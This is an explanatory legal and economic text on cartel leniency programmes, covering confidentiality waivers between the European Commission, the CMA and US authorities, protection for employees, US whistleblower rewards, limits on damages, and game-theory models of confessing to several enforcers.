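In DHL, the Court of Justice exposed a weakness in these safeguards when it held that the notice does not bind NCAs. The ECN+ Directive has since turned part of the notice into law, but for leniency statements it kept only the exception for companies that have applied to both authorities. A written promise is therefore no longer enough for one NCA to share a leniency statement with another.

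### Why companies worry about their documents

A company that confesses risks damages claims from customers, investigations in countries where it has not applied for leniency, and retaliation by the other cartel members. Business groups emphasize the damages claims most. BIAC's *Roundtable on challenges and co-ordination of leniency programmes* (2018), a submission by the body that represents business at the OECD, says that companies often name exposure to these claims as the main reason for their declining interest in leniency. A confession gives claimants more evidence against the company, and they may sue it before they sue the other members.

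A 2014 EU directive on damages claims forbids national courts to order anyone to disclose a leniency statement. UK courts may not order it either, and nobody can use a leniency statement as evidence in a UK competition claim. But neither rule covers documents that already existed, such as the sales manager's emails. The CMA also warns that its published decision will identify the companies that received leniency and reveal at least some of the information they supplied.

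These rules do not bind American judges, and claimants in a US damages case can demand relevant documents from the company they are suing. The Commission therefore began to accept oral statements, in which A's lawyer speaks and officials record and transcribe her words. This leaves A with no copy to hand over, as does the eLeniency system that has largely replaced oral statements. The CMA takes similar precautions, even letting an applicant sign its cooperation letter at the CMA's office and leave it there.

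Under American law, a company that confesses also risks waiving legal privilege, which normally lets it keep its lawyers' advice out of court. It loses that privilege if it voluntarily shows the advice to an outsider, even one who promises to keep it secret. The Antitrust Division does not treat disclosures in a leniency application as giving up the privilege, but a judge hearing a customer's claim may disagree.

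When A signs a full waiver, its information comes under the receiving authority's confidentiality rules, which may be weaker than the sender's. BIAC has called on authorities to adopt a common approach to protecting leniency files. But if A has confessed to both authorities, the one with the weaker rules already has a confession from A. The waiver should then add much risk only if A told one authority more than the other, or if officials' notes of their discussions are easier for claimants to obtain than the confession itself.

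Authorities that offer no leniency pose a separate risk to companies that confess. BIAC cited media reports that staff of the Andean Community, a group of South American states, had recommended fining several companies the legal maximum. Those companies had themselves reported the conduct to the Colombian and Ecuadorian authorities.

### What a waiver contains

The International Competition Network's *Leniency waiver templates and explanatory note* (2014) provides a standard text for each kind of waiver. A waiver can be oral or written. It names the authorities involved, applies to one cartel investigation, and has no end date unless the company sets one. It does not permit disclosure to anyone else. After consulting the authorities, A can add wording about the confidentiality rules that the receiving authority must follow.

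The US Federal Trade Commission's model waiver shows how much a waiver can cover, although American agencies use it in merger and civil cases, not for leniency. The company lets the agencies share its documents, data, testimony and conversations with a named foreign authority, including anything officials have incorporated into their internal analyses. The company keeps its protection against direct or indirect disclosure to third parties.

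### How authorities use waivers

The most urgent use of a waiver is to time raids. If the Commission searches B's Brussels office at nine on a January morning, it is five in the afternoon in Tokyo. B's staff there could hear about the search before they go home, then spend the night deleting files. In Washington it is three in the morning, and B would have several hours to prepare before the office opened. With a waiver, the authorities can choose a better hour. If one of them is not ready to search, it can order B to hand over documents or preserve evidence that same day.

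The authorities also have to decide which offices to search, whether to search private homes, and whose phones to look for. The International Competition Network tells them to check beforehand that the applicant has given each of them the same information. Otherwise one team might search for evidence from 2019 onwards while another already knows that the cartel began in 2017.

After the raids, a full waiver helps authorities interpret the evidence. In a case involving a cartel among makers of tubes for televisions and computer monitors, the Commission and the US Department of Justice discussed whether the dates on certain documents put the day or the month first. A meeting dated 03/11 could have taken place in March or November, which affected how long the Commission could say the infringement had lasted.

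Companies can benefit from waivers too, because two authorities that discuss a case are less likely to fine a company for the same sales. Five shipping companies that carried cars between Europe and other continents applied to the Commission for leniency, and their waivers let it talk regularly with other authorities that were investigating them. One topic was whether to base fines on voyages into Europe, out of Europe or both. In its 2018 decision the Commission counted both but applied a 50% reduction, because part of the harm fell outside Europe.

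### First in Brussels, third in London

Suppose A is first in Brussels but third in London, behind B and C. In London it can still get a reduced penalty, but not full immunity. It has told the Commission everything, including that the cartel began in 2017, not 2019 as it first thought. It has not yet told the CMA about the two extra years.

Under a procedural waiver, the two authorities could plan raids together and A would risk little. Under a full waiver, the Commission could tell the CMA about 2017, and a longer cartel normally means a higher penalty. Under its rules, the CMA ignores the extra years when it calculates A's penalty if A gives it new evidence of them. But this protection does not apply if the CMA already has evidence of those years, or has asked for documents about them, when A comes forward.

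If the Commission mentions 2017 to the CMA on Monday and A reports it on Friday, A may be too late. A could argue that a conversation between officials is not evidence, but that argument would fail if the CMA had responded by asking for the meeting notes on Tuesday. If the two years added £4 million to the penalty, the delay could cost A that amount, less any leniency discount.

A's lawyers can avoid this by sending new evidence to both authorities on the same day. They could also offer the CMA only a procedural waiver at first. It normally expects a full waiver, but it invites applicants to raise any sensitivities promptly.

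A's waiver covers only A's confession. If A disputes its third place in London, the Commission may want to know what B told the CMA and when, but the CMA would need B's consent to share that.

A waiver covering the US would be more dangerous for A. If B already holds the US marker, A cannot get leniency there, and a full waiver would let the Commission describe A's confession to prosecutors who could charge A. A would have a strong reason to refuse, at least until it had negotiated a plea. The International Competition Network says that many authorities expect a company to grant full waivers unless it has compelling reasons not to, but only for places where it has made similar leniency applications.

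### Whether waivers should be compulsory

Waivers are formally voluntary, but a company that refuses one may put its immunity at risk. The CMA treats waivers as part of the cooperation it expects, and an applicant that fails to cooperate fully can lose all its protection. Because the CMA may need to talk to other authorities urgently, it advises lawyers to settle with their clients whether to grant a waiver before applying. Making waivers a formal condition would go further, because a company would lose the chance to explain a refusal.

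Supporters of requiring waivers can argue that an authority gives up a large fine in return for help in proving the case, and that a company that blocks coordinated raids withholds some of that help. A company that controls what authorities tell each other can also describe a cartel as small in one country and large in another. Full waivers make that harder because officials can compare the two accounts.

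A company that dislikes the waiver condition, however, can decide not to confess, leaving the authorities with nothing to share. Mondaq's *Guidelines on Enhancing Cross-Border Leniency Cooperation*, a commentary for companies and their lawyers, warns that applicants can now expect to provide waivers everywhere they apply. It advises them to weigh the risks of wider sharing, including class actions by customers. In one economic model, wide sharing leads to fewer confessions. The effect is hard to measure because companies that decide not to confess have no reason to explain their decision.

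The case for requiring a waiver is strongest for procedural waivers, which reveal little and are needed quickly. It is also fairly strong for full waivers between two authorities that have both promised A immunity, because neither can use the shared information to fine A. It is much weaker if A is third in one of the queues, because the waiver would help that authority increase A's fine.

Authorities could reduce that risk by adopting the written promise from the ECN's notice. London would receive A's full confession on condition that it did not use the information to raise A's penalty, but it could still use the information against B and C. The promise would not protect A from damages claims by its customers. The CMA has proposed exempting the first confessor from such claims, but according to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed*, the European Commission firmly opposes the idea.

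## When immunity covers the company but not its people

If firm A is first to confess, the authority spares it the fine. The sales director who rigged the bids may still face prosecution, and carmakers that overpaid for mirrors can still sue. A cartel member therefore has to consider three kinds of exposure:

- the company's own penalty;
- the personal liability of its managers and staff, which can include fines, prison and a ban on serving as a director;
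- follow-on damages, the compensation that victims claim in court after an authority has found an infringement.

The table shows how a successful immunity application affects the company and its people. It includes Germany as an example of an EU state with criminal cartel law. Bid rigging is a crime there, with a maximum sentence of five years.

| | Company's penalty | Managers and staff | Follow-on damages |
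|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | No criminal charges or fine | Type A leniency protects current staff who cooperate; Type B does so at the Antitrust Division's discretion | A pays for the harm from its own sales, without the usual tripling, if it helps the claimants |
| **European Commission** | No fine | The Commission cannot punish individuals, but member states can, within the limits of Article 23 of the ECN+ Directive | A stays liable, mainly to its own customers and suppliers |
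| **United Kingdom** | No fine | Staff who cooperate may avoid prosecution and disqualification as directors | A stays liable, mainly to its own customers and suppliers |
| **Germany** | No fine from the national authority | Article 23 requires protection, but lets a state allow its prosecutors to weigh each case | Same as for the European Commission |

### Protection for employees

The personal risk is greatest in the United States, where a cartel offence carries up to ten years in prison. *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter, 2026 Edition* (2026), from the American law firm Axinn, counts 29 individuals and only five companies charged by the Antitrust Division in 2025. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Division, described the aim of its criminal programme as "maximum incarceration".

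Type A leniency removes this risk for current employees who cooperate, but it does not automatically cover anyone who has left. If the manager who ran the cartel until 2023 has since retired, company A may need his account of those years, but it has to ask the Division to protect him. Until the Division agrees, his own lawyer will probably tell him to say nothing.

In the EU, national law once determined whether a company's immunity also protected its staff. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union reasoned that companies might not confess if they were unsure whether their managers could still be fined, disqualified or imprisoned. Competition Policy International (2019) listed the poor fit between leniency and individual sanctions, especially criminal ones, among the problems the ECN+ Directive was meant to fix.

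Article 23 of the Directive covers former employees as well as current ones. It sets three conditions:

- The company's application must disclose its part in a secret cartel and be the first to supply enough evidence for immunity.
- The employee must actively cooperate with the competition authority pursuing the case.
- The company must have applied before the authorities made the employee aware of the proceedings that could lead to a sanction.

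To escape criminal penalties, the employee must also cooperate with the prosecutors, who can otherwise carry on with their investigation.

The first condition does not require A to keep its immunity. Suppose A's finance department later shreds documents and A loses its immunity for failing to cooperate. On a literal reading, a sales director who kept helping the authority would still be protected. That seems sensible, since few people would confess to a crime if their protection depended on how their colleagues behaved for the next five years.

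A member state may let its authorities merely reduce an employee's criminal sentence, or decide case by case whether to impose one, by weighing his help against the public interest in punishing him. The authorities may also count his personal responsibility for the cartel against him. The people who organised a cartel usually know most about it, so the witnesses an authority most needs may have the least certain protection.

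Article 23 also covers only the staff of companies that apply for immunity. If B comes second and applies for a reduced fine, member states may protect its employees but don't have to. The protection applies only to laws with broadly the same aims as EU competition law, such as laws against bid rigging. If A's director also bribed a carmaker's purchasing manager, prosecutors could still charge him with bribery.

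The UK has made protection depend more heavily on applying first. In October 2025 the CMA told companies in *Cartels being first to apply for leniency matters more than ever* (2025) that immunity was now guaranteed only if they applied before an investigation began (Type A). The City of London Law Society had objected to the draft rules because it feared that later applicants would have less reason to come forward if their directors lost automatic protection from disqualification.

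### Immunity in Brussels, prosecution in Washington

Suppose A organised the mirror cartel. Its sales director, who lives in Munich, set up the meetings and rigged bids to carmakers in Germany and the United States. No one else has confessed to any authority. A applies in Brussels, where an organiser can still get immunity, and could avoid a €200 million fine.

The Commission cannot punish the director, but German prosecutors can. Article 23 should help him. Under the Directive, the Commission is a competition authority, so an application to the Commission can protect an employee in Munich. The German competition authority must make sure that the Commission and the prosecutors are in contact. But if German law lets prosecutors weigh his case individually, his leading role will count against him.

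He could lose even that protection, despite having confessed in good faith, if the Commission leaves the German part of the case to the national authority and B reaches that authority before A. Article 23 refers to the company's application to the authority "pursuing the case", and in a split outcome like DHL's, A would not be first there.

He has no protection in the United States, where neither he nor A can get leniency because they organised the cartel. He could avoid travelling there, but US prosecutors might ask another country to extradite him.

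A still needs his help, because he was at the meetings and A must make its staff available for interviews to keep its immunity. If his testimony raises A's chance of perfecting its marker from 60% to 95%, his refusal to talk costs A an expected €70 million. He might also destroy evidence. According to the Directive's recitals, managers who hear of a planned application might do this to hide their own part, which could endanger the application.

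A can pay for his lawyer, but it can't give him immunity in Washington. If he sits on A's board, he will be voting on whether to increase his own risk of prison. The other directors would be wise to exclude him from the decision and get him separate legal advice, although doing so warns him of what they are considering.

How much a confession in Brussels adds to his danger depends on what has happened in Washington:

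| Position in Washington | Can A's application protect him? | Effect of confessing in Brussels |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody has applied, and A qualifies** | Yes, if A applies there too and he cooperates | His risk falls if A files in both places |
| **B holds the marker** | No, though he can try to negotiate with prosecutors | Small, because B has probably named him already |
| **Nobody has applied, but A organised the cartel** | No | Large, because raids in Europe may alert American prosecutors |

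In the first case, A's interests and the director's align, and he has a strong reason to want the American filing sent first. When B already holds the marker, silence in Brussels would do little to protect him. A has to choose between its immunity and his safety only in the last case, and a board that puts its colleague first may keep the whole cartel secret.

### Employees who confess first

In the United States, an employee who took part in a cartel can apply for leniency without his employer, but only if the Antitrust Division did not already know about the cartel. According to the Division's FAQ, "only one organization or individual can receive leniency per conspiracy". A junior manager who applies before company A could therefore shut it out of both Type A and Type B leniency. A tip from an employee who did nothing wrong would at least leave Type B open.

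Employees used to have little reason to enter this race alone. On 8 July 2025 the Justice Department gave them one when it announced rewards of up to 30% of any criminal fine their information helps to recover. The Division runs the programme with the US Postal Service because existing law already allowed rewards for reporting offences that affect the mail. A connection to the mail is easy to show. In the first rewarded case, Axinn notes, mailing car ownership papers was enough.

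That case concerned EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used vehicles. It bought another platform in November 2020 and did not immediately stop employees there from rigging bids with a second company and placing fake bids to push up prices. The Justice Department announced on 29 January 2026, in *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, that EBLOCK had agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine and that the whistleblower had received $1 million, which is about the maximum share. The normal range is 15–30%, so an employee would receive $15 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine.

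King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), by Ryan Tansey, a former Division section chief who helped launch the programme, sets out the detailed rules. A reward requires a fine of at least $1 million and information that is new to the Division. The Division may already know about the cartel, so an employee who explains a code word halfway through an investigation can still earn a reward. Several people can share a reward.

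The employee must also give the information voluntarily, so he is too late if he waits until prosecutors subpoena him. He is probably also too late once A has a marker, because A's application obliges its staff to cooperate. So by applying for a marker, A can both protect its place in the queue and remove its employees' reason to go to the Division.

People who took part in the cartel can earn rewards unless they coerced others or clearly led or originated it. Gibson Dunn's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces New Whistleblower Reward Program* (2025) says they can generally seek individual leniency at the same time. They have good reason to, because a reward alone does not protect anyone from prosecution, according to Bloomberg Government's *How to Know When to Use DOJ's Antitrust Whistleblower Program*. Tansey thinks prosecutors would usually agree not to charge a guilty employee who had helped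 them, because otherwise few would come forward, but the rules do not guarantee such an agreement.

### Do rewards help or harm company leniency?

Rewards make silence riskier for a company because every employee who knows about the cartel now has a financial reason to report it, and A can't tell which of them will. An internal complaint also gives A something close to a deadline. If an employee reports the cartel to A's compliance team and then goes to the Division within 120 days, the Division treats him as having reported on the earlier date. He can therefore wait before going to the Division, but he has a reason to go before the 120 days end.

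The opposing argument is that rewards can keep companies from getting leniency they would have sought. According to Mondaq's *DOJ's New Whistleblower Rewards Program Raises Stakes for Antitrust Compliance*, an employee's tip may start an investigation that rules out leniency for his employer altogether. Employees need not report internally first, so A may have lost its place before its lawyers hear of the cartel. A company that expects this may also see less reason to look for cartels among its own staff.

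An invented example shows when each argument should prevail. Company A has just discovered the cartel. If prosecutors convict the company without a confession, it will pay $160 million in fines and damages. With leniency, it will pay $20 million in damages. If it confesses and finds that an employee has already taken the only leniency place, it will plead guilty and pay $110 million in total.

Suppose first that no employee has reported. Without rewards, A has a 10% chance of conviction if it stays silent, so silence has an expected cost of $16 million, which is less than the cost of confessing. If rewards raise that chance to 30%, the expected cost of silence rises to $48 million, and A should confess.

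Now suppose an employee does hold the place, but his evidence is thin and gives prosecutors only a 50% chance of convicting A. Silence costs A $80 million, less than the $110 million for a late confession. The employee's report has therefore discouraged A from helping prosecutors, who are left with a weak case.

A does not know which situation it is in. With these figures, it should still confess unless it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that an employee has confessed first. Rewards should therefore speed up confessions by companies that act on the day they find the emails. Rewards do more harm when companies learn of a cartel late, or when the Division gives its only place to an employee who knows little.

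It is too early to tell which effect is larger. Assefi said in early 2026 that it was becoming "a rarity" for an antitrust investigation not to include a whistleblower, and Axinn reports a "frenzy" of tips. But these remarks are about tips, and a large number of tips is consistent with either more or fewer confessions by companies. The officials and lawyers who describe a faster race also have an interest in saying so, since the Division wants companies to confess and law firms sell advice on how to do it.

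### Damages after a confession

An employee can sometimes escape punishment entirely, but his employer normally still has to compensate the cartel's victims. In the United States, victims can claim three times their loss, and each cartel member can be liable for the harm that all of them caused. If the mirror cartel overcharged American buyers by $50 million, including $10 million on A's sales, A could owe $150 million.

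The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act (ACPERA), which Congress passed in 2004 and made permanent in 2020, reduces the damages owed by a company with leniency. A then owes only the actual loss caused by its own sales, in this example $10 million. In return, it must give the claimants a full account of the facts, hand over relevant documents and make witnesses available. A judge decides whether its help was satisfactory, so A can't be certain when it confesses that its damages will be limited. Victims can use A's evidence to pursue the other cartel members for the rest.

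European law limits the first confessor's liability differently. The CMA's *Opt-out collective actions regime review* describes the UK version, which makes an immunity recipient liable mainly to its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers. It has to compensate other victims only if they can't recover their full loss from the rest of the cartel. With the same figures in pounds, A would pay £10 million if the other members could cover the remaining £40 million.

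In October 2025 the CMA proposed reducing A's share to zero. The exemption would cover only Type A applicants that sign an immunity agreement and keep to it. A court could withdraw it if victims could not get full compensation elsewhere, for example because the other members were insolvent. The CMA mainly argues that a right to compensation is worth little if nobody discovers the cartel. If the mirror cartel had a 10% chance of being discovered without A, its victims could expect at most £5 million. If the exemption persuaded A to confess, they could claim the full £50 million from B and C.

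The UK government took up the idea on nearly the same terms. Under its proposal, described in Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026), the Competition Appeal Tribunal could set the immunity aside where victims would otherwise go uncompensated. But that safeguard leaves A exposed if B and C go bankrupt, which A can't predict when it confesses. The government's consultation ran from 17 July to 25 September 2026, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026).

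According to Jones Day's *UK Government Proposes Targeted Reforms to the Competition Redress and Enforcement Landscape* (2026), the proposed exemption from damages claims could make early disclosure a decisive advantage. The effect would be smaller for an international cartel, because a British exemption would not stop claims in Germany or the United States. The CMA expects the extra incentive to work at least for cartels "with a UK focus". Cleary Gottlieb told the CMA that admitting a breach of UK law can be extremely damaging in courts outside the UK and the European Economic Area. For example, a company might save £10 million in London but strengthen a much larger claim against it in New York.

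Jones Day reported that Maria Jaspers, the European Commission's senior cartel official, objected that the exemption would restrict victims' compensation and weaken the authorities' own cases. The Commission often needs evidence from several companies, and a "larger carrot" for the first could "chill the interest" of the others.

Her first objection is strong where A would have confessed anyway, or where B and C cannot pay and the court leaves the exemption in place. Otherwise the victims recover the same total, and the exemption only changes who pays it. Her second objection has force because B and C would have to cover the £10 million that A no longer owes, which gives them more to lose from a finding that the cartel existed. If A's evidence is enough to prove the case, B can't avoid paying damages by staying silent and may as well cooperate for a lower fine. But B has more reason than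 before to withhold its evidence if the case depends on it.

Jaspers also thinks the Commission can attract confessions without the exemption. Freshfields' *European Commission says leniency returns* reports that she credits part of the recovery in applications to the Commission's no-names consultations. In Germany, however, the Monopolkommission, which advises the government on competition, consulted on its own proposal to exempt leniency applicants from damages, according to ION Analytics.

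## What game theory says about confessing to several enforcers

In every country where firms A and B sell, each firm's best choice depends on what the other will do. Game theorists analyse such choices by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither firm wants to change as long as the other keeps to its own. They have written a great deal about confessing to one authority but very little about confessing to several. Choi and Gerlach (2010) give the fullest model in *Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation*. They found that a cartel is easier to sustain when two authorities ignore each other, and that sharing confessions can lead to more confessions or fewer.

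### A cartel that faces two authorities

Two identical firms sell the same product in two identical countries. If they fix prices, they earn a joint profit of π per country per period and split it equally. If they compete, they earn nothing. A firm that undercuts its partner takes all of π once, and the two then compete in both countries forever. The firms discount future profit by a factor δ, so with δ = 0.9, a euro of profit next period is worth 90 cents today.

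Each country has its own authority. A period runs as follows:

1. The firms decide whether to collude.
2. They set their prices at the same moment.
3. Each authority has a chance α of receiving a lead, such as a customer's complaint. If it does, it opens an investigation.
4. The firms decide, again at the same moment, whether to confess to one authority, to both or to neither.
5. If nobody confesses to an authority that is investigating, it still has a chance β of convicting both firms.
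6. The firms collect their profits and pay their fines.

A firm that confesses alone pays nothing, and its partner pays the full fine, *F*. If both confess, each has an even chance of coming first and so expects to pay *F*/2. A conviction eliminates the cartel's profit in that country for the current period, but the firms can collude there again in the next.

### The limits in a single country

Suppose first that the firms sell in only one country and plan to confess whenever an investigation opens. In a period without an investigation, each earns π/2. In a period with one, each earns nothing and expects to pay *F*/2. Adding up all future periods, the plan is worth this much to each firm:

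*V*<sub>R</sub> = [(1 − α)π/2 − α*F*/2] / (1 − δ)

A firm could instead undercut its partner and take π at once. The cartel therefore holds only if *V*<sub>R</sub> is at least π, which puts a limit on the ratio of the fine to the profit:

*F*/π ≤ (2δ − 1 − α)/α

With δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the limit is seven times the cartel's joint profit for one period. A cartel that always confesses can survive a fine up to that size. Above it, the occasional fine reduces profit so much that each firm does better by undercutting the other. The chance of conviction, β, does not appear in the formula because the firms confess before the authority has to prove anything.

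Now suppose that the firms plan to stay silent. That plan is worth

*V*<sub>N</sub> = [(1 − αβ)π/2 − αβ*F*] / (1 − δ)

The main temptation now comes during an investigation, when a firm can confess alone and escape the fine. It then gets nothing from this period and nothing from the future, because the cartel is over. Silence is stable only if it is worth more than that:

(1 − β)π/2 − β*F* + δ*V*<sub>N</sub> ≥ 0

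This rearranges to

*F*/π ≤ (1 − β[1 − δ(1 − α)]) / (2β[1 − δ(1 − α)])

With the same δ and α, the fine must exceed about 8.3 times the joint profit for silence to break down if the authority convicts 30% of the cartels it investigates (β = 0.3), and about 3.9 times if it convicts 60% (β = 0.6).

Silence can be stable even when it is not the firms' best plan. If β is above one half, an expected fine of *F*/2 may be cheaper than a large risk of paying *F*. The firms then prefer to confess once *F*/π exceeds (1 − β)/(2β − 1), which is 2 at β = 0.6. At that β, they stay silent if *F*/π is at most 2, confess when investigated if it is between 2 and 7, and cannot sustain a cartel if it is above 7. At β = 0.3, they stay silent up to a ratio of 8.3 and cannot sustain a cartel above that.

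The case β = 0.5 lies between the other two. Both firms would always earn more if both stayed silent, but above a ratio of about 4.8 each would betray the other by confessing. Between about 4.8 and 7, they collude and both confess, which is the prisoner's dilemma that a leniency programme is meant to create.

These are high ratios. If A and B together make €100 million a year from fixing prices in the EU, and A has a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, a fine of 10% of that turnover gives a ratio of only 1. At that ratio, the model predicts silence for all three values of β if there is only one authority.

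### Confessing to one authority and staying silent before the other

Now suppose the firms sell in both countries and the authorities share no information. If the firms plan to stay silent everywhere, the second country does not make the cartel more stable, because the temptation to confess doubles along with the profits at stake.

Two firms in a cartel can plan to stay silent if only one of two authorities investigates, and to confess to the same one if both do, while staying silent before the other. Choi and Gerlach show that this partial confession can sustain a cartel where complete silence would fail.

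Suppose β = 0.3, the joint profit is €100 million per country and the fine is €900 million, which is above the limit for silence in a single country. A firm that stays silent during an investigation has a 70% chance of earning €50 million and a 30% chance of paying €900 million, so it expects to lose €235 million this period. In a single country, future collusion is worth only about €194 million to the firm, too little to offset that loss, so it confesses. Because both firms can foresee this, the cartel never forms.

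When the cartel is under investigation in two countries, both firms confess in one of them. Staying silent in the other still costs each firm €235 million, but a firm that confesses there now loses its future profits in both countries, which are worth about €368 million. Each firm therefore stays silent in the second country, and the cartel survives.

On these figures, partial confession sustains a cartel up to a ratio of about 10.5, compared with 8.3 for firms that sell in one country. It can also replace confessions that the authorities would otherwise receive. At β = 0.5 and a ratio between 4.8 and 6.3, firms in a single country would confess whenever they were investigated, whereas firms in two countries confess only when both authorities investigate, and then only to one of them. At β = 0.6 partial confession never arises, because the firms prefer either silence or full confession.

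Bernheim and Whinston showed in 1990 that firms which meet in several markets can use a strong cartel to sustain a weak one, provided the markets differ. Here the countries start out identical, but the firms make them differ by confessing in one.

Partial confession differs from a split outcome like DHL's because, in the model, both firms choose the same authority and chance decides which of them gets immunity there.

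There is little evidence that real cartels agree on where to confess. Choi and Gerlach give the example of ductile pipe, where the American and Canadian authorities investigated the same companies in parallel. In September 1995 Canada Pipe pleaded guilty in Canada in return for a lower fine, while the American authorities eventually concluded that they lacked the evidence to prosecute. This matches the outcome in the model, but one company's guilty plea does not show that the cartel had agreed on where to confess.

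### How sharing information changes the choice

In the next case, the authorities share leads and evidence from their own investigations but keep confessions confidential. In the model, a lead in either country opens investigations in both, so each authority's chance of investigating rises from α to α(2 − α), or from 10% to 19%. If either authority proves its case, the other can use the evidence to convict too, so when β = 0.3, the firms' chance of conviction in each country rises from 30% to 51%.

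Both changes make staying silent less attractive, and neither affects a firm that confesses everywhere once an investigation has begun. Choi and Gerlach find that this kind of sharing leads to more confessions and fewer cartels. Confessing to only some authorities remains attractive, however, because an authority does not pass on what the firms tell it.

If the authorities share confessions as well, confessing in only one country becomes the worst choice. The model assumes that a confession passed to the other authority always leads to a conviction there, and immunity does not carry over. If two firms both confess in the same country only, each expects to pay *F*/2 there and all of *F* in the other. Each would do better to confess in both and pay *F*/2 twice, so the firms now choose between confessing in both countries and confessing in neither.

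The table shows what each firm can expect, in millions of euros, in a period when both authorities investigate and share leads and evidence. The joint profit is €100 million per country and the fine is €200 million.

| The firms' plan | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent in both countries** | −155 | −275 |
| **Confess in one, and the confession stays confidential** | −125 | −175 |
| **Confess in one, and the authorities share the confession** | −300 | −300 |
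| **Confess in both** | −200 | −200 |

In both columns, the firms confess to one authority as long as it does not share the confession. When the authorities begin to share confessions, firms that face a 30% chance of conviction stay silent, which costs them €155 million instead of €200 million, so the number of confessions falls from one to none. Firms that face a 50% chance confess to both authorities, so the number rises from one to two.

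The next table applies the model's formulas to other fines, still with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. Each figure is a value of *F*/π, and no cartel survives when *F*/π exceeds the last figure in a cell.

| β | Authorities share nothing | They share leads and evidence | They share confessions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | Silence up to 8.3, one confession up to 10.5 | Silence up to 0.6, one confession up to 4.5 | Silence up to 3.1, two confessions up to 3.2 |
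| **0.5** | Silence up to 4.8, one confession up to 6.3, full confession up to 7 | One confession up to 3.5 | Silence up to 0.5, two confessions up to 3.2 |
| **0.6** | Silence up to 2, full confession up to 7 | One confession up to 2, two up to 3.2 | Silence up to 0.2, two confessions up to 3.2 |

Most of the benefit comes from sharing leads and evidence. At β = 0.3, this alone cuts the highest ratio at which a cartel can survive from 10.5 to 4.5. Sharing confessions cuts it further, to 3.2, because some cartels can survive only by confessing to one authority in confidence. But sharing confessions also stops firms from confessing at most ratios below 3.2.

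Choi and Gerlach conclude that authorities are right to be cautious about sharing confessions. They quote Scott Hammond, then a senior official at the US Antitrust Division, who in 2003 called the Division's confidentiality policy "a necessary inducement to encourage leniency applications". Their model's results support his view when authorities seldom win without a confession and fines are modest, but mostly contradict it when authorities win half their cases without one. The model also assumes that firms cannot refuse to let authorities share their confessions, whereas most authorities need a waiver.

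### When the authorities have interests of their own

Choi and Gerlach assume that both countries offer leniency. *Coordinating Antitrust Policies Against International Cartels* (Kawagoe, Takizawa and colleagues, 2007) examines whether they would. In its model, each authority chooses whether to add a leniency programme to its own investigations, knowing that a discovery in one country can lead to a discovery in the other. Whether they offer leniency depends on the authorities' goals.

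*国際カルテルに対するリニエンシー制度の国際協調問題*, a longer discussion paper by the same team (Iwanari, Kawagoe and colleagues, 2006), gives the full calculations. Suppose each authority has a 20% chance of finding the cartel on its own, each always learns of the other's discovery, and the fine is €100 million per firm. Without leniency, each country has a 36% chance of convicting the two firms and collects €72 million on average.

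If one country adopts leniency and the firms confess there, that country collects €100 million from whichever firm confesses second. The other country gets the evidence without having to grant immunity, so it collects €200 million. An authority that wants to maximise fines would adopt leniency if its neighbour had not, but would prefer that its neighbour adopt it instead. In equilibrium, one country has a programme and the other free-rides on it. If each authority has more than about a 29% chance of finding the cartel on its own, ordinary investigations bring in more than €100 million and neither country adopts leniency.

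In the model, a confession makes detection certain, so a country whose authority wants to maximise its chance of detecting cartels adopts leniency whatever the other country does.

The weak point of the free-riding result is Iwanari and colleagues' assumption that the firms confess wherever leniency is available. In the example, confessing costs the two firms €300 million in total fines, while silence would cost them €144 million on average. If the firms can settle on the plan that suits them best, they will stay silent, and neither country will collect the extra money. The same problem arises with other figures, because an authority can raise its revenue through leniency only if the firms end up paying more than before. The result therefore holds only if the firms distrust each other enough to confess anyway.

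A later model gives another reason why authorities may not cooperate. In *Nationalistic bias in collusion prosecution*, Garcia, Paz y Miño and Torrens (2024) considered a cartel that earns profits abroad. The firms' home country may prefer to delay prosecution, since a case at home would alert the foreign authority and end those profits. This complicates Choi and Gerlach's most favourable result. Sharing leads works well if both authorities keep looking for them, but a government that wants to protect its exporters may respond to a sharing agreement by searching less.

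### Sacrificial cartels

A confession about one cartel can also protect another when there is only one authority. *Antitrust Leniency with Multi-Product Colluders* (Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti, 2013) models two firms that fix the prices of two products, based on interviews with American defence lawyers.

When an investigation opens, each firm's lawyers search for evidence and estimate the chance that the authority will win without a confession. The two firms' estimates differ slightly, and this small uncertainty leaves the game with only one equilibrium where there would otherwise be several. In that equilibrium, each firm confesses if its estimate is above a threshold and stays silent if it is below.

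Let *m* be the chance that a firm's lawyers find enough evidence to apply for leniency, and let *k* be the value of receiving leniency as a share of the value of escaping detection altogether. The threshold is then

1 − *k*(4 − *m*)/(4 − 2*m*)

If *m* = 0.75 and *k* = 0.2, the threshold is 74%. A firm should then stay silent whatever its partner does if the chance of conviction is below 50%, and confess whatever its partner does if the chance is above 80%. Between 74% and 80%, it confesses only because it fears that its partner will.

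American prosecutors ask a company convicted over one product whether it has colluded over others. The company has to answer before it knows whether they have any evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that prosecutors will investigate the second product, and an 80% chance that they will win if they do. The overall risk is 8%, far below the threshold, so both firms deny everything. Without the question, the firms would have waited, and if an investigation had opened, each would have faced an 80% risk and a partner about to confess. But a firm that has denied the second cartel may no longer be able to get leniency for it, and neither can its partner, so the question has accidentally helped them commit to silence.

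Marshall and colleagues conclude that firms could exploit this by forming a "sacrificial" cartel in a minor product and confessing to it to protect a more valuable one. They also find that Leniency Plus, which they call Amnesty Plus, can weaken the race to confess. A firm that loses the race over one product can recover by reporting a cartel in another, so it worries less about losing. With the same figures, the threshold for confessing rises from 74% to 80%.

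The Swiss company Roche kept quiet about one cartel while another was being prosecuted. The United States prosecuted a cartel in citric acid before it uncovered a much larger one in vitamins. When asked about vitamins during the citric acid case, the Roche executive Kuno Sommer said he knew of no such cartel. Roche later paid a $500 million fine over vitamins, and Sommer served four months in prison. Nothing in this history suggests that Roche had set up the citric acid cartel to protect the vitamin cartel.

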